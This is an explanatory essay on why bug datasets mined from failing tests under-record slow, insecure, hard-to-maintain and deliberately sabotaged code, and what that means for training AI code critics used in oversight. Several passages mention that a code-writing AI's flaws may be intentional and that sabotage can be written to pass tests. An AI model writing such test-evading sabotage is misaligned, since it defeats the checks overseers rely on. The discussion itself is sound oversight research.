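# Selection bias toward observable failures in bug datasets mined by running code

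## How running code produces a bug dataset, and the argument against relying on it

Researchers who train AI models to find or repair software bugs need large collections of faulty programs. One easy way to build such a collection is to have a language model write code, run it, and keep every case where a test fails or the program crashes. Each flaw in the resulting execution-mined bug dataset comes with a failing run. But this method creates a selection bias, because it only captures flaws that running the code exposed. The dataset may leave out slow code, code that is hard to maintain, security holes that nobody has triggered yet, and sabotage written to pass the tests. A model that learns to judge code from such a dataset may then miss the same kinds of flaws.

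### Critics, and where their training flaws come from

A critic is a model trained to find or score flaws in another model's output, in this case code. Some critics comment on particular lines, and others return only a verdict or a number.

Part of the case for AI code reviewers is the volume of code that now needs review. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of these reviewers, cites figures from 806 open-source projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor. The projects added 281% more lines of code in their first month with it than before, although the effect wore off after two months. People do not read code any faster than before, and OpenAI trained an automated reviewer for this reason. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, and add that nobody can assume a code-writing system is trustworthy. Its flaws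 might be accidental or intentional.

The other part is that bugs can be hard to spot by reading a patch. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The task was to make one kind of database lookup reject any value other than true or false. The agent put a check in the right place and wrote a test for it. The patch looks fine, but the check still lets the number 1 through because Python treats 1 as equal to "true". Guo and colleagues gave a small reviewing model nine patches with omissions of this sort and no other information, and it accepted all nine.

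Scalable oversight is the problem of how a weaker person or model can reliably supervise a stronger system. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) argues that critics can help because a supervisor who could not solve a task, or grade a whole answer to it, may still be able to point out something wrong in the answer. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives reason for caution, arguing that for today's coding agents, checking a solution has become harder than producing one.

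Training a critic requires flaws that are already known. A neat way to get them is to use inserted bugs, which a person or a model adds to working code on purpose, so their location and nature are known from the start. The drawback is that they are less realistic. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's CriticGPT mostly on inserted bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, they found that these bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot than the errors people had already caught in ordinary model output, but were unlike the mistakes models naturally make.

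That mismatch can be large. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that pairs the same programming tasks with faulty solutions from different sources. For one version, annotators made one to four small damaging edits to a correct solution. For another, a language model attempted the task and got it wrong. Without any test output, Anthropic's Sonnet repaired 76.4% of the annotators' bugs and 13.4% of the errors made by the open model gpt-oss-20b. Some of that gap is unsurprising, since an inserted bug leaves most of a correct program intact. But a critic that will be used on model-written code should be trained on errors that models make.

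Generating more bugs automatically does not remove this bias by itself. Choi and colleagues also had a model invent bugs for itself to fix, rewarding it for edits that broke a test and were neither trivial nor hopeless to repair. The invented bugs became less realistic, and the model got worse at repairing bugs made by people. A failing test confirms that an edit broke something, but not that anyone would ever make that mistake.

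### How FeatAdd collects a bug

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) tried to collect large numbers of natural mistakes by having an agent do ordinary development work and waiting for it to make them. They call the procedure FeatAdd, for feature addition.

They began with 128 Python repositories that an earlier project, SWE-smith, had set up so that the code and its tests would run. In each one, they had a coding agent, driven by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, think up a new feature and build it. They told the agent not to break any existing functionality and to make a complex edit, with at least two related changes in different files. When the agent submits its work, the pipeline runs the repository's existing tests. If at least one test fails, the pipeline stores the change as a bug, along with the failing test and its output. A language model then turns that output into a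 bug report like one a user might file. If every test passes, there is no bug to store, and the paper's diagram of the pipeline shows the agent continuing to change the code until a test fails.

One of the published examples comes from Faker, a library that generates dummy data such as names and addresses. The change added a module for technology terms. An existing test compares the modules the library finds with a fixed list of expected modules. The new module was not on the list, so the test failed and the change went into the dataset.

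That may not be a flaw at all, since the new module looks like the feature itself and the list in the test was out of date. In another example, from the syntax highlighter Pygments, the test failed with a message congratulating the developer on improving the colour contrast. So the rule "keep it if a test fails" lets in some changes that are arguably fine.

In a hypothetical change to the same Faker library, the agent adds another feature and, along the way, rewrites the lookup function to reload every module from disk on every call. The function still returns the same list, and the tests only compare results with expected results, so they all pass. The pipeline therefore stores nothing, even though the program might be ten times slower.

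A test oracle is the rule for deciding whether a program behaved correctly on a run. In the Faker test, the rule is that two lists must match. An exercised input is one on which the tests ran the code. An observable failure is a crash or wrong result that the oracle detects on an exercised input. The extra module caused an observable failure, but the slow lookup did not, because the oracle does not check time. A latent defect is a flaw that has not yet caused an observed failure. Functional correctness means returning the specified results. A non-functional flaw is a defect in speed, memory use, security or maintainability that can leave ordinary test results unchanged.

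Slowness is close to a pure case of the last kind. *Navigate, Understand, Communicate* (2017), a study of how developers track down slow code, borrows a definition from Jin and colleagues, who describe performance bugs as defects that fairly simple code changes can remove, with a large gain in speed, "while preserving functionality". If the fix doesn't change the program's results, the defect didn't either. Some performance bugs do fail visibly. *Understanding and Finding JIT Compiler Performance Bugs* (2026), on compilers that translate a program into machine code while it runs, reports that 7.33% of the performance bugs it examined caused a crash or hang. The rest gave no such clear signal, and developers often had to find them by comparing one run with another. Programmers also don't often write tests that would help. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at changes that coding agents made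 specifically to speed software up, and only 11% of them came with a performance test or benchmark.

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) discards any candidate bug that pushes the test run past two minutes, to save computing time. This removes the worst slowdowns, which might otherwise have been noticed because the tests took so long, along with any other bug that takes too long to check.

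Running code can catch a non-functional flaw, but only if somebody has written a test for the property involved. BugPilot's examples include a memory leak in Typeguard, a library that checks data types while a program runs. Objects that should have disappeared after a check stayed in memory, and the bug got into the dataset because this made a test fail. People mostly have not written tests for speed or readability.

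### What BugPilot counted

The FeatAdd set holds 785 bugs from 86 repositories. An average FeatAdd change touches 4.2 files, against 1.2 for SWE-smith, whose bugs come mainly from rewriting or scrambling single functions. The difference is real but smaller than these averages suggest, because about half of the files in FeatAdd changes are newly created and about half of the changed lines are documentation, according to an appendix to the paper. FeatAdd bugs were still harder to fix. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41.4% of them, compared with 65.9% of SWE-smith's.

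To see what kinds of bug they had, Sonwane and colleagues pooled theirs with bugs from other collections, including SWE-smith and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real repository issues graded by whether a patch passes the project's tests. A language model summarised the bugs and then summarised the summaries, until ten types remained:

- changed or incompatible interfaces
- faulty logic
- mishandled inputs and boundary values
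- wrong arguments passed between classes
- missing imports or names
- stale or shared state
- copying errors
- breaches of an outside specification
- mishandled files and other resources
- leaks of credentials or other sensitive data

FeatAdd's bugs spread fairly evenly over these types, much as human-made ones do, while SWE-smith's lean towards faulty logic.

Of the ten bug types, the last, which covers leaks, is non-functional because it concerns security. The description of stale state also lists memory growth among its symptoms. No type covers slow code or code that is hard to maintain. The appendix prints an example from FeatAdd for every type except the leaks. The missing types shouldn't be read as a finding about how agents write code, because each collection in the pool had used failing tests to confirm its bugs, and the count includes only bugs confirmed that way.

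BugPilot trained repair agents, which receive a bug report and have to fix the problem. A critic has the different task of reading code and working out whether there is a problem. Adding FeatAdd examples to an existing training mix raised a 32-billion-parameter model from 49.9% to 51.9% on SWE-bench Verified, while adding the same amount of SWE-smith data raised it to 50.5%. This is a small gain in fixing reported bugs, as judged by tests. It doesn't directly show what a critic would learn from the same data, so BugPilot serves here only as an example of how bugs are collected.

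### The argument in four steps

The case against relying on such datasets to train critics runs as follows.

1. Tests record only observable failures.
2. A critic learns from what the tests record.
3. The flaws most important for overseeing stronger models are under-recorded.
4. So the critic may miss them.

Almost by definition, tests record only observable failures. How much they leave out is an open question, and it depends on the chance that a given flaw makes a given set of tests fail (its reveal probability). The evidence comes from rechecking code that passed its tests and looking for flaws by other means. SWE-smith offers a hint. In one of its procedures, Yang and colleagues asked a language model to put bugs into working functions, and only 56.0% of the results broke a test. They explain such shortfalls by saying that some edits did no relevant harm and others did harm in places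 the tests do not cover. Nobody sorted the discarded 44% into these two groups, so the number of real bugs among them is unknown. I would guess it is not small, since the model had been told to write bugs.

The Qwen Team puts the general point more strongly, writing that unit tests "cover only a thin layer of intent".

*SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) is a clear case of a critic learning from what the tests record. The critic takes the full record of a coding agent's attempt at a task, with some tasks drawn from SWE-smith, and answers yes or no to whether the agent succeeded. In the reinforcement learning stage, an answer that agrees with the unit tests is rewarded with +1 and any other answer with −1. The slow Faker lookup passes its tests, so a critic that answers "no" because of the slowdown receives −1. This is worse than leaving the slow program out, as a collection of bugs alone would,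 because a pass/fail collection counts it as a good example and training pushes the critic to judge it a success.

This argument has limits because critics start out as general language models. They have already been trained on a great deal of text about slow queries and insecure code before their final training on recorded failures.

The claim about under-recording includes a value judgement that dormant security holes and sabotage matter more to oversight than ordinary wrong results. A saboteur who knows that tests will run has every reason to write harmful code that passes them. Whether a type of flaw is under-recorded is a factual question, and answering it requires comparing bug records from different sources, such as test failures, user complaints and security audits. Stronger models may make the under-recording worse. Sonwane and colleagues concede that FeatAdd could stop being useful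 if the model adding features no longer breaks tests. That model might still make mistakes, but they would be the kind the procedure cannot collect.

A sceptic can answer that ordinary wrong results are most of what a reviewer needs to catch. Of the 154 GPT-5.4 attempts that Guo and colleagues examined, 101 were defective, and 76 of those omitted required behaviour, as the Django patch did. Official tests exposed every one. That is a good reason to keep using execution-mined data alongside other data. But the official tests also defined "defective", so these results cannot establish how common the other flaws are.

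Logic alone does not establish that the critic may miss these flaws. Practice at spotting crashes might improve a model's reading of code in general, and then it would catch slow or insecure code too. Only training experiments can settle this, ideally by comparing two critics that differ only in their training flaws, using examples that all passed their original tests. Research on program repair gives some reason for concern. When Choi and colleagues steered training with a reference pool of only human-made bugs, their model fixed 67.5% of the bugs that annotators had inserted and between 11% and 12% of the errors that language models had made. With a pool that mixed the sources, it fixed 65.0% and 21.3%. The mix of examples can therefore affect which bugs a model learns to fix, even when every bug fails a test, as all of these did.

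Measuring what a critic misses has the same selection problem as training it. On Hu and Chong's held-out attempts, training raised accuracy from 57% to 78%, but unit tests decided which answers were right, so a critic could have approved every slow program without losing accuracy. Human labels only partly solve this. Trębacz and colleagues measured how many known problems their reviewer found, and they point out that the test set contained only issues people had already identified.

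## When a flaw becomes a visible failure

How much a bug dataset mined by running code leaves out depends on each flaw's reveal probability, the chance that running the code exposes the flaw. Software-testing researchers worked out what determines this probability long before anyone trained a model to critique code. They started from the fact that a program can run a faulty line and still give the right answer.

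### From a faulty line to a failed test

Suppose an online shop charges £4 to deliver orders up to 5 kg and £9 to deliver heavier ones. The shop has separate code for members' orders, and a bug in that code leaves out the last item when adding up the weight. Four things have to happen for a test to expose the bug.

1. The test must reach the faulty code. An order from a non-member never runs it.
2. The fault must corrupt the program's state, meaning the values it holds in memory. If the last item is an emailed gift card, which weighs nothing, the total is still right.
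3. The corruption must spread to the output. If the order weighs 3 kg and the program makes it 2 kg, the charge is £4 either way.
4. The test must check the part of the output that is wrong. A test that looks only for an order confirmation will pass whatever the charge.

In *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis*, Voas (1990) developed a method for finding the places in a program where a fault "can easily hide". The method is based on whether execution reaches a fault, whether the fault corrupts the program's state, and whether that corruption spreads to the output. It became known as PIE, for propagation, infection and execution. In their textbook *Introduction to Software Testing*, Ammann and Offutt add the check on the output and call the whole chain reachability, infection, propagation and revealability.

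PIE estimates its three probabilities by experiment. To estimate how often inputs reach a line, the tester runs the program on many random inputs and counts how many execute it. To estimate how often a mistake there would corrupt the state, the tester slightly alters the line and compares the stored values with the original ones. In an example from Voas and Miller's *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, 345 of 1,000 executions of an altered line produce different values, so the chance of corruption is about 0.345. To estimate how often corruption would spread to the output, the tester pauses the program, overwrites a variable with a random value, resumes the run and checks whether the result changes. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, because the method only compares the program with an altered copy of itself.

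Code that maps many possible inputs to a few possible outputs is especially likely to cancel an error. In *A Dynamic Testing Complexity Metric*, Voas gives the example of computing the remainder after division by 2. If a programmer typed 4 instead of 2, the result would still be right for half of all whole numbers. The shop's two price bands cancel some errors in the weight in the same way.

The reveal probability for a single test, q, is the product of the four chances, each one taken given that the step before it has happened. Say 20% of test orders come from members, and 90% of those end with an item that weighs something. Leaving that item out changes the price band in 10% of these cases, and half of the tests that would then produce a wrong charge check the charge. This gives

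q = 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.009.

Because the chances multiply, one tiny chance makes q tiny, and a single zero makes it zero. (Voas's own score for a line of code is a weighted average of his three estimates. That works for deciding which lines need attention, but it isn't the chance of a failure.)

If a test suite has n independent tests, a flaw goes undetected only if all n miss it, so the chance that at least one test fails is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The delivery bug has about a 36% chance of being detected in 50 tests and about a 99% chance in 500. With 500 tests, a flaw with q = 0.001 has about a 39% chance of being detected, and one with q = 0.000001 has about a 0.05% chance. A 50% chance of detecting the rarer flaw would take roughly 693,000 tests.

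Voas and Miller cite the same expression from Richard Hamlet, who used it to calculate how confident a tester can be after n tests without a failure. They conclude that testing finds the large-impact faults early, and that "smaller and smaller impact errors are the only type to survive undetected". They use "impact" to mean how often a fault makes the program fail, which can be very different from how much damage it does. A login page that accepts one secret password from anybody would almost never fail a test, but that flaw could be the worst in the program.

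The formula is only a rough guide, because real tests are not independent draws. Many tests in a project follow similar paths, so the five-hundredth may add very little, but testers also aim at code they have not yet tested. Malaiya, von Mayrhauser and Srimani (1993), in *An Examination of Fault Exposure Ratio*, analysed data from projects in the United States and Japan and found that the rate at which testing exposed each remaining fault tended to rise when few faults were left. They attribute this to real testing being more efficient than random testing, especially near the end.

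Neither effect makes much difference to a flaw that appears on very few inputs. Johnson-Matthews (2024) points out in *Model-driven Test Design* that a function averaging three ordinary whole numbers has roughly 80 octillion possible inputs (an 8 followed by 28 zeros). A flaw might appear for only one combination, and a programmer who wanted it to survive testing could choose which one.

### The oracle problem

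Checking an output requires knowing what it should have been. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys how testers deal with this. It compares real test oracles with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict and that nobody has except in trivial cases. A real oracle can accept wrong behaviour or reject right behaviour. In a mining pipeline, the first error keeps a flaw out of the dataset and the second lets sound code in, as arguably happened with BugPilot's new Faker module.

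A crash is nearly always a mistake, so a pipeline can count crashes as failures without any description of what the program is for. Barr and colleagues call this an implicit oracle, and note that even crashes can be acceptable in a system designed to find them. A pipeline can catch a wrong delivery charge only if somebody has written down the price bands and turned them into a test. Where no such description exists, a person has to judge the output, which is slow and expensive. Automated mining will therefore tend to favour crashes and failures in behaviour that somebody had already specified.

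An oracle could check more than returned values, since the survey's definition of an observation includes running time, power consumption and the heat a program gives off. The slow Faker lookup has a reveal probability of zero under a suite that only compares lists, but it could be close to one under a suite with a strict time limit.

### Flaws that no run would show

A flaw with a reveal probability of zero under one test suite can still be revealed by a suitable test, even if nobody has written it. For the delivery bug, that test needs a member's order close to a price boundary. For a dormant security hole, it needs the attacker's input and some check on what the program then gives away, and for slow code it needs a timer.

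Poor maintainability is different because it doesn't change how a program behaves. If a programmer copies the same block of code into nine files, or gives every variable a misleading name, no choice of input and no check on the program's behaviour can distinguish it from a tidy version. Voas compares two programs that compute the same function, one in a single line and the other through a string of repeated steps. He calls the longer one "ridiculous" but correct, and agrees that it is harder to read and debug. Yet the two programs score about the same on his measure, because tests would reveal mistakes in them about equally well.

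Voas and Miller go further and say that a fault with no chance of causing a failure "is not technically a fault at all". By that definition, messiness alone is not a fault. Software maintainers would disagree, because programmers are more likely to make mistakes when they change messy code. Such a mistake may well make a test fail, but the dataset will then contain the mistake and not the mess that led to it.

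Better tests and additional oracles can therefore raise the probability of revealing slow or insecure code. But a person or tool has to examine the code itself to find out whether it is hard to maintain.

### A thousand invented flaws

An invented example shows how these differences affect a dataset. A model has written many programs, of which 1,000 contain one flaw each and the rest contain none. The pipeline runs a test suite on every program and keeps those that fail. The reveal probabilities below are for the whole suite and are not estimates for any real collection.

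| Kind of flaw | Number | Reveal probability | Expected number mined | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 40% | 92.6% |
| Maintainability | 250 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| Performance | 150 | 0.04 | 6 | 15% | 2.8% |
| Security | 150 | 0.06 | 9 | 15% | 4.2% |
| Sabotage | 50 | 0.02 | 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.216 (average) | 216 | 100% | 100% |

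Functional flaws make up 40% of the flaws the model wrote but about 93% of those the pipeline collected. Someone who saw only the mined set would conclude that this model hardly ever writes slow or insecure code. Each kind of flaw has its share multiplied by the ratio of its reveal probability to the average reveal probability, so the share of functional flaws grows by a factor of 0.5/0.216, or about 2.3.

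Functional flaws would still make up 71% of the mined set even if the reveal probabilities for performance, security and sabotage flaws were all five times higher. Collecting more programs would not reduce the imbalance. A pipeline that started with 10,000 flaws in the same proportions would yield 2,160 bugs, about 93% of them functional.

More testing reduces the bias, up to a point. If the pipeline ran ten independent suites like the first, it would catch nearly all of the functional flaws, about 50 of the performance flaws, 69 of the security flaws and 9 of the pieces of sabotage. The functional share of the caught flaws would fall to about 76%. With unlimited testing it would fall to 53%, but no further, because no test would reveal the 250 maintainability flaws.

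Even this may be too hopeful, because a reveal probability of 0.04 for a whole group is an average. Every slow program might have a 4% chance of failing, or 4% of them might be so slow that they always hit a time limit while the others never fail. In the second case, ten suites of the same kind would find the same six programs each time.

### What a critic learns from passes and failures

When a test fails, the people training a critic learn that the program is probably flawed. When every test passes, they learn much less, because the tests may have missed a flaw. Machine-learning researchers call such data positive-unlabelled, meaning that some of the positive examples (here, the flawed programs) are labelled and everything else is an unsorted mixture of flawed and sound programs. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, where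 a record that doesn't mention diabetes may belong to a healthy person or to someone with undiagnosed diabetes.

*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) analyzes what happens when a standard training method treats unlabelled examples as negative. Let p(x) be the chance that a program x has a flaw, and e(x) the reveal probability of that flaw. The program gets a label only if it has a flaw and the tests reveal it, so the chance of a label is e(x)p(x). A critic that fits the test results well learns this product instead of p(x).

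Suppose 100 programs load their data in the same suspicious way. Eighty of them are wastefully slow (p = 0.8), and the tests reveal one in twenty of these flaws (e = 0.05), so four programs fail and 96 pass. For another program of this kind, the score that best fits the critic's training data is 0.04, although the chance of a flaw is 0.8.

Lowering the critic's alarm threshold would not fix this, because the critic also ranks programs in the wrong order. A program with only a 10% chance of a functional flaw, and a reveal probability of 0.5 for that flaw, scores 0.05 and ranks above the program that is probably slow.

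The bias would be easy to correct if every flaw had the same reveal probability. Elkan and Noto proved that every score would then be too low by the same factor, so the ranking would be right and dividing by that factor would recover the true probabilities. In a test on artificial data, they labelled a random 20% of the positive examples, then estimated that fraction as 0.1928 from 20 labelled examples held back from training.

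Bekker and Davis describe a less restrictive case in which the ranking is also preserved. Positive examples may be less likely to get a label the more they look like negative ones, just as doctors are less likely to diagnose a disease with few symptoms. A critic would therefore still put programs in the right order if the flaws that tests reveal were also the easiest to recognise in the code. These need not be the same flaws, because tests depend on what happens when the code runs. An experienced programmer might spot a wasteful database query at a glance even though every test passes, but need an hour to find a misplaced boundary that fails half the suite.

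If the reveal probability of each flaw were known, the bias could be corrected. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, count each labelled example as 1/e examples, where e is its reveal probability, and subtract the extra ones from the negative side. In the thousand-flaw example, the six slow programs would count 25 times each, which restores the original 150. The one piece of sabotage would count 50 times, which also gives the right total, but the critic would be learning about sabotage from a single case. There is also about a 36% chance that the pipeline would catch no sabotage at all. For maintainability flaws, e is zero, so 1/e is undefined and there are no mined examples to count.

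In practice nobody knows e for each program, and it can't be estimated from the labels alone. If a certain kind of code rarely fails its tests, it may have few flaws, or it may have many that the tests rarely reveal. Bekker and colleagues address this by assuming that e depends on fewer features than the flaw itself does. With that assumption, their classifiers did better than ones that treated the labels as a random sample. Such assumptions are hard to justify for code, and *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) still describes biased labels as a particularly challenging setting. A more direct way to estimate e is to find flaws by some other method and check how many of them the tests caught.

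The same bias can make a critic's recall look too high when its trainers measure it on mined bugs. Recall is the fraction of all positives that a classifier finds, and Bekker and Davis explain that labelled examples give a fair estimate of it if they are a random sample of the positives. A critic that finds 90% of functional flaws and nothing else would find 180 of the 216 mined bugs, a recall of 83%, but only 360 of the full 1,000 flaws, a recall of 36%.

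### Discarding passing code or labelling it clean

The scores above assume that the trainers use passing programs as examples of clean code. Bekker and Davis call this the "most naive" assumption about unlabelled data, but say that people often make it because it lets them use ordinary training methods. A pipeline that stores only failures, as BugPilot's does, avoids this assumption, and a critic trained on its data can learn very different things from one trained with passing programs as clean examples.

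Of the 100 suspicious programs, four fail and 96 pass, but 76 of those 96 are slow. If the trainers label every passing program clean, the critic is trained on four flawed examples and 96 supposedly clean ones, which produces the score of 0.04. If they instead discard the passing programs, and careful reviewers supply the 20 that really are clean, the critic is trained on four flawed examples and 20 clean ones. Its score rises to about 0.17, which is four times higher but still much too low.

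The gap is widest for code that is always bad. If all 100 programs were slow and the tests caught five, labelling the rest clean would give the critic 95 wrong examples and a score of 0.05. Discarding the rest would leave five flawed examples and no clean ones, so the critic could learn to object every time. If the tests caught none, discarding the programs would leave the critic with no information about this kind of code, while labelling them clean would give it 100 wrong examples.

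Training by reward has the same effect. In the thousand-flaw example, 144 of the 150 slow programs pass the tests. Hu and Chong's scheme gives a critic +1 for agreeing with the tests and −1 for disagreeing. A critic that objected to all 150 programs would be right every time but would receive an average reward of −0.92, while one that approved them all would receive +0.92.

Discarding passing code is safer but doesn't fully remove the problem, because training a critic to tell good code from bad requires examples of good code. One source is the repaired version of each mined bug. The repair fixes whatever made the test fail, but any slow or insecure code elsewhere in the program remains in an example marked clean.

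### When prior knowledge could break the prediction

This describes a critic that learns about flaws only from test results and has enough of them to fit closely. Real critics also learn from pretraining on general text. The work on positive-unlabelled learning described here does not cover this, so what follows is inference.

Pretraining could supply information about p(x) that does not depend on e(x), which the test results lack. A model may have learned from thousands of programmers' complaints online that a certain pattern is usually slow, whether or not a test ever failed. That knowledge is most likely to survive when the trainers discard passing code, since nothing in the training data then contradicts it. It may also survive if the final training is brief, or if users later ask the critic a different question from the one it was trained on. For example, a critic trained to predict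 whether code will pass its tests might still answer well when asked whether the code is slow.

The prediction should hold best for a critic that gives a single verdict after long training on data where every passing program counts as clean. Prior knowledge could even make such a critic worse. A model that easily recognises slow code can learn from the 144 passing examples not to count slowness as a flaw, while a model that can't recognise slow code can't treat it differently from other code.

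## What different ways of finding bugs record

If the chance of recording a bug depends on how people look for it, collections built in different ways should contain different mixes of bugs, even when the software is similar. Researchers have compared such collections for years, mostly for reasons unrelated to training AI models.

### Fixed bugs that leave a record

Most software projects keep a list of reported problems and a separate history of code changes. Researchers build bug datasets by linking each report to the change that fixed it, often relying on developers to have mentioned the report's number when they saved the change. Many developers leave the number out, and Nguyen, Adams and Hassan (2010) explain in *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* that researchers then have to guess which changes and reports belong together.

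Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009), in *Fair and balanced?*, found strong evidence in several projects that the fixes with such a link are not a fair sample of all fixes. Nguyen and colleagues later found biases in a commercial project with strict rules about these records too, so sloppy record-keeping does not seem to be the only cause.

Somebody had noticed and fixed every one of these bugs, linked or not. So a dataset can be unrepresentative even when no test decides what goes into it. This is a problem for Elkan and Noto's simple correction, which assumes a random sample of flaws.

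### What reviewers object to

In code review, another programmer reads a change, usually before the project accepts it. Unlike a test, a reviewer can object to code that works.

In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 388 findings from nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software, and 371 from 23 reviews by students. They called a finding functional if the flaw could make the program fail when it runs, and an evolvability finding if it concerned how easy the code is to understand and change. About 75% of all the findings did not affect the program's visible behaviour. Excluding false alarms, evolvability accounted for 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students'.

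*Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) examined the changes programmers made to code during review rather than reviewers' comments, which an author can ignore. The researchers considered more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review code continuously, and found only two that did. In ConQAT, a tool for monitoring software quality, 81% of 892 changes in a random sample of tasks did not alter the program's function. The same was true of 75% of 361 changes in its most recent tasks. In GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules, the figure was 69% of 216 changes. A single task supplied 93 of those 216, so the GROMACS figure could easily have been different. But both research teams counted doubtful cases as functional, which would tend to understate the share of other flaws.

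About three quarters of what reviewers find is code that is hard to maintain, but none of BugPilot's ten bug types covers such code.

This kind of flaw may not make up three quarters of all flaws, because some functional flaws were already gone before the review. The company's programmers had tried out their features, and the students had run automated tests. Mäntylä and Lassenius point to another study in which reviewers found a larger share of functional defects in code that had passed only minimal tests. Review also favors flaws that are easy to spot by reading the code.

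Many of the findings were also small. In the open-source projects, about 20% of the changes were to comments and 10% were to names. Counting findings gives a badly named variable the same weight as a memory leak. Still, about half of the evolvability findings in the earlier study concerned the structure of the code, such as duplicated logic or a function in the wrong module, and these problems can slow later work. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues with two systems that did the same thing but differed in structure. Programmers took 28% longer to add features to the messier system and 36% longer to fix errors in it.

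Neither study has much information on slow code or security holes, because their shared classification has no category for either. They are good evidence that test failures leave out maintainability problems, but weak evidence about other kinds of flaws.

Beller and colleagues note that earlier researchers compared code review with testing by counting only functional defects, which ignores most of what review achieves. Scoring a critic only on bugs that made a test fail has the same flaw.

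### The bugs that maintainers fix and the bugs that agents find

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of finding bugs in the same code: the everyday work of the people who maintain the project, and a search by an AI agent.

The team took snapshots of 20 open-source projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript on 1 January 2025, and went through the 13,254 changes that developers made over the next 18 months. They used a language model to identify 4,296 changes that fixed bugs and to split them into 4,763 separate bugs. They traced the faulty code back to the January snapshot and dropped any bug introduced later. After merging duplicates, they had 2,457 bugs that were present in January and that maintainers later fixed. They did not require a link to a bug report, because of what Bird and colleagues had found.

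The list contains some mistakes. An AI auditor rejected 8.5% of the entries, and a manual check of 100 entries rejected 12. The auditor rejected only six of those 12, so the team kept the whole list.

They then gave the January snapshots to coding agents running ten different models. An agent simply told to audit a whole project found less than 1% of the bugs, so they divided the code into 740 portions and ran a separate session on each. Even then, no configuration that searched all 20 projects found more than 20.8% of the maintainers' bugs. Precision, the share of an agent's reports that matched a bug on the list, never exceeded 8.1%.

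A report that matches no maintainer's fix may still describe a real bug. Paina and colleagues had a panel of other AI models judge 100 reports from each of nine models. The panel confirmed 96% of the reports that matched a fix and 84% of those that didn't. The researchers estimate that more than two thirds of the valid bugs found by the agents would remain unfixed for at least ten years at maintainers' current pace.

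The 84% may be too high. One author graded 180 of the reports without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of those where both reached a decision. In all nine disagreements, the panel had accepted a report that the author rejected. The author was also unsure about 43 reports, 35 of which the panel had confirmed. The author judged 75% of the other 137 reports to be real. Even at that rate, most of the reports were right, and the record of fixes leaves out a great many real bugs.

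### How the two sets of bugs differ

Paina and colleagues compared the two sets by having language models sort all the bugs into 33 types. These six show some of the largest differences.

| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| No code for one of the supported kinds of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Entry missing from a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Wrong public description of the data a function takes or returns | 4.5% | 1.1% |
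| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Empty, zero or missing value not handled | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Wrong text-matching pattern | 1.9% | 4.7% |

Agents did relatively well on bugs that a reader can spot in a few lines, such as a loop that stops one step early. Maintainers more often fixed omissions. For example, if a program should convert dates from ten formats but handles only nine, the code for those nine may look perfect. A reader has to know about the tenth format to notice the problem, whereas a user with a file in that format finds out at once. The Django patch that let the number 1 through was hard to judge for much the same reason.

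The bugs that AI reviewers find and the bugs that maintainers fix also differ within each type. Paina and colleagues ran one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Luna, ten times on the same code. For a typical type of bug, the runs overlapped with each other 6.3 times as much as they overlapped with the maintainers' fixes. Models from different companies also tended to find the same bugs. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug the maintainers had fixed if nine runs of Luna had all found it, and a 5% chance if none of them had. A second AI reviewer from another company may therefore add less protection than hoped.

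The researchers also sorted the bugs by trigger, meaning what it takes to see the failure.

| What it takes to see the failure | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| A particular input | 74.3% | 83.9% |
| A particular environment, such as one operating system or library version | 10.8% | 4.7% |
| A person looking at the output or using the interface | 3.8% | 0.7% |
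| Unlucky timing, simultaneous tasks or heavy load | 6.8% | 4.6% |

These differences fit how each side worked. A popular project has users on many kinds of computer who complain when a chart looks wrong. The agents mostly read code, and they could run small experiments only in one fixed environment with no network connection.

### Whether people favour failures they can see

Paina and colleagues hypothesise that these patterns arise because people are more likely to find and fix bugs that cause observable failures or contradict what the software is supposed to do, while agents find logic errors with subtler effects. The study did not test this hypothesis, but if it is right, the maintainers' record has a selection bias much like the one in execution-mined datasets.

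Bugs that show up only in a certain environment or on the screen are hard to find by reading code, so it makes sense that they come mostly from people who use the software. But bugs that appear in ordinary use make up a smaller share of the maintainers' fixes than of the agents' reports in every agent configuration compared, even though they are the most visible of all. The maintainers may have fixed most of these bugs before January 2025, leaving few for the following 18 months, but the data can't show whether they did.

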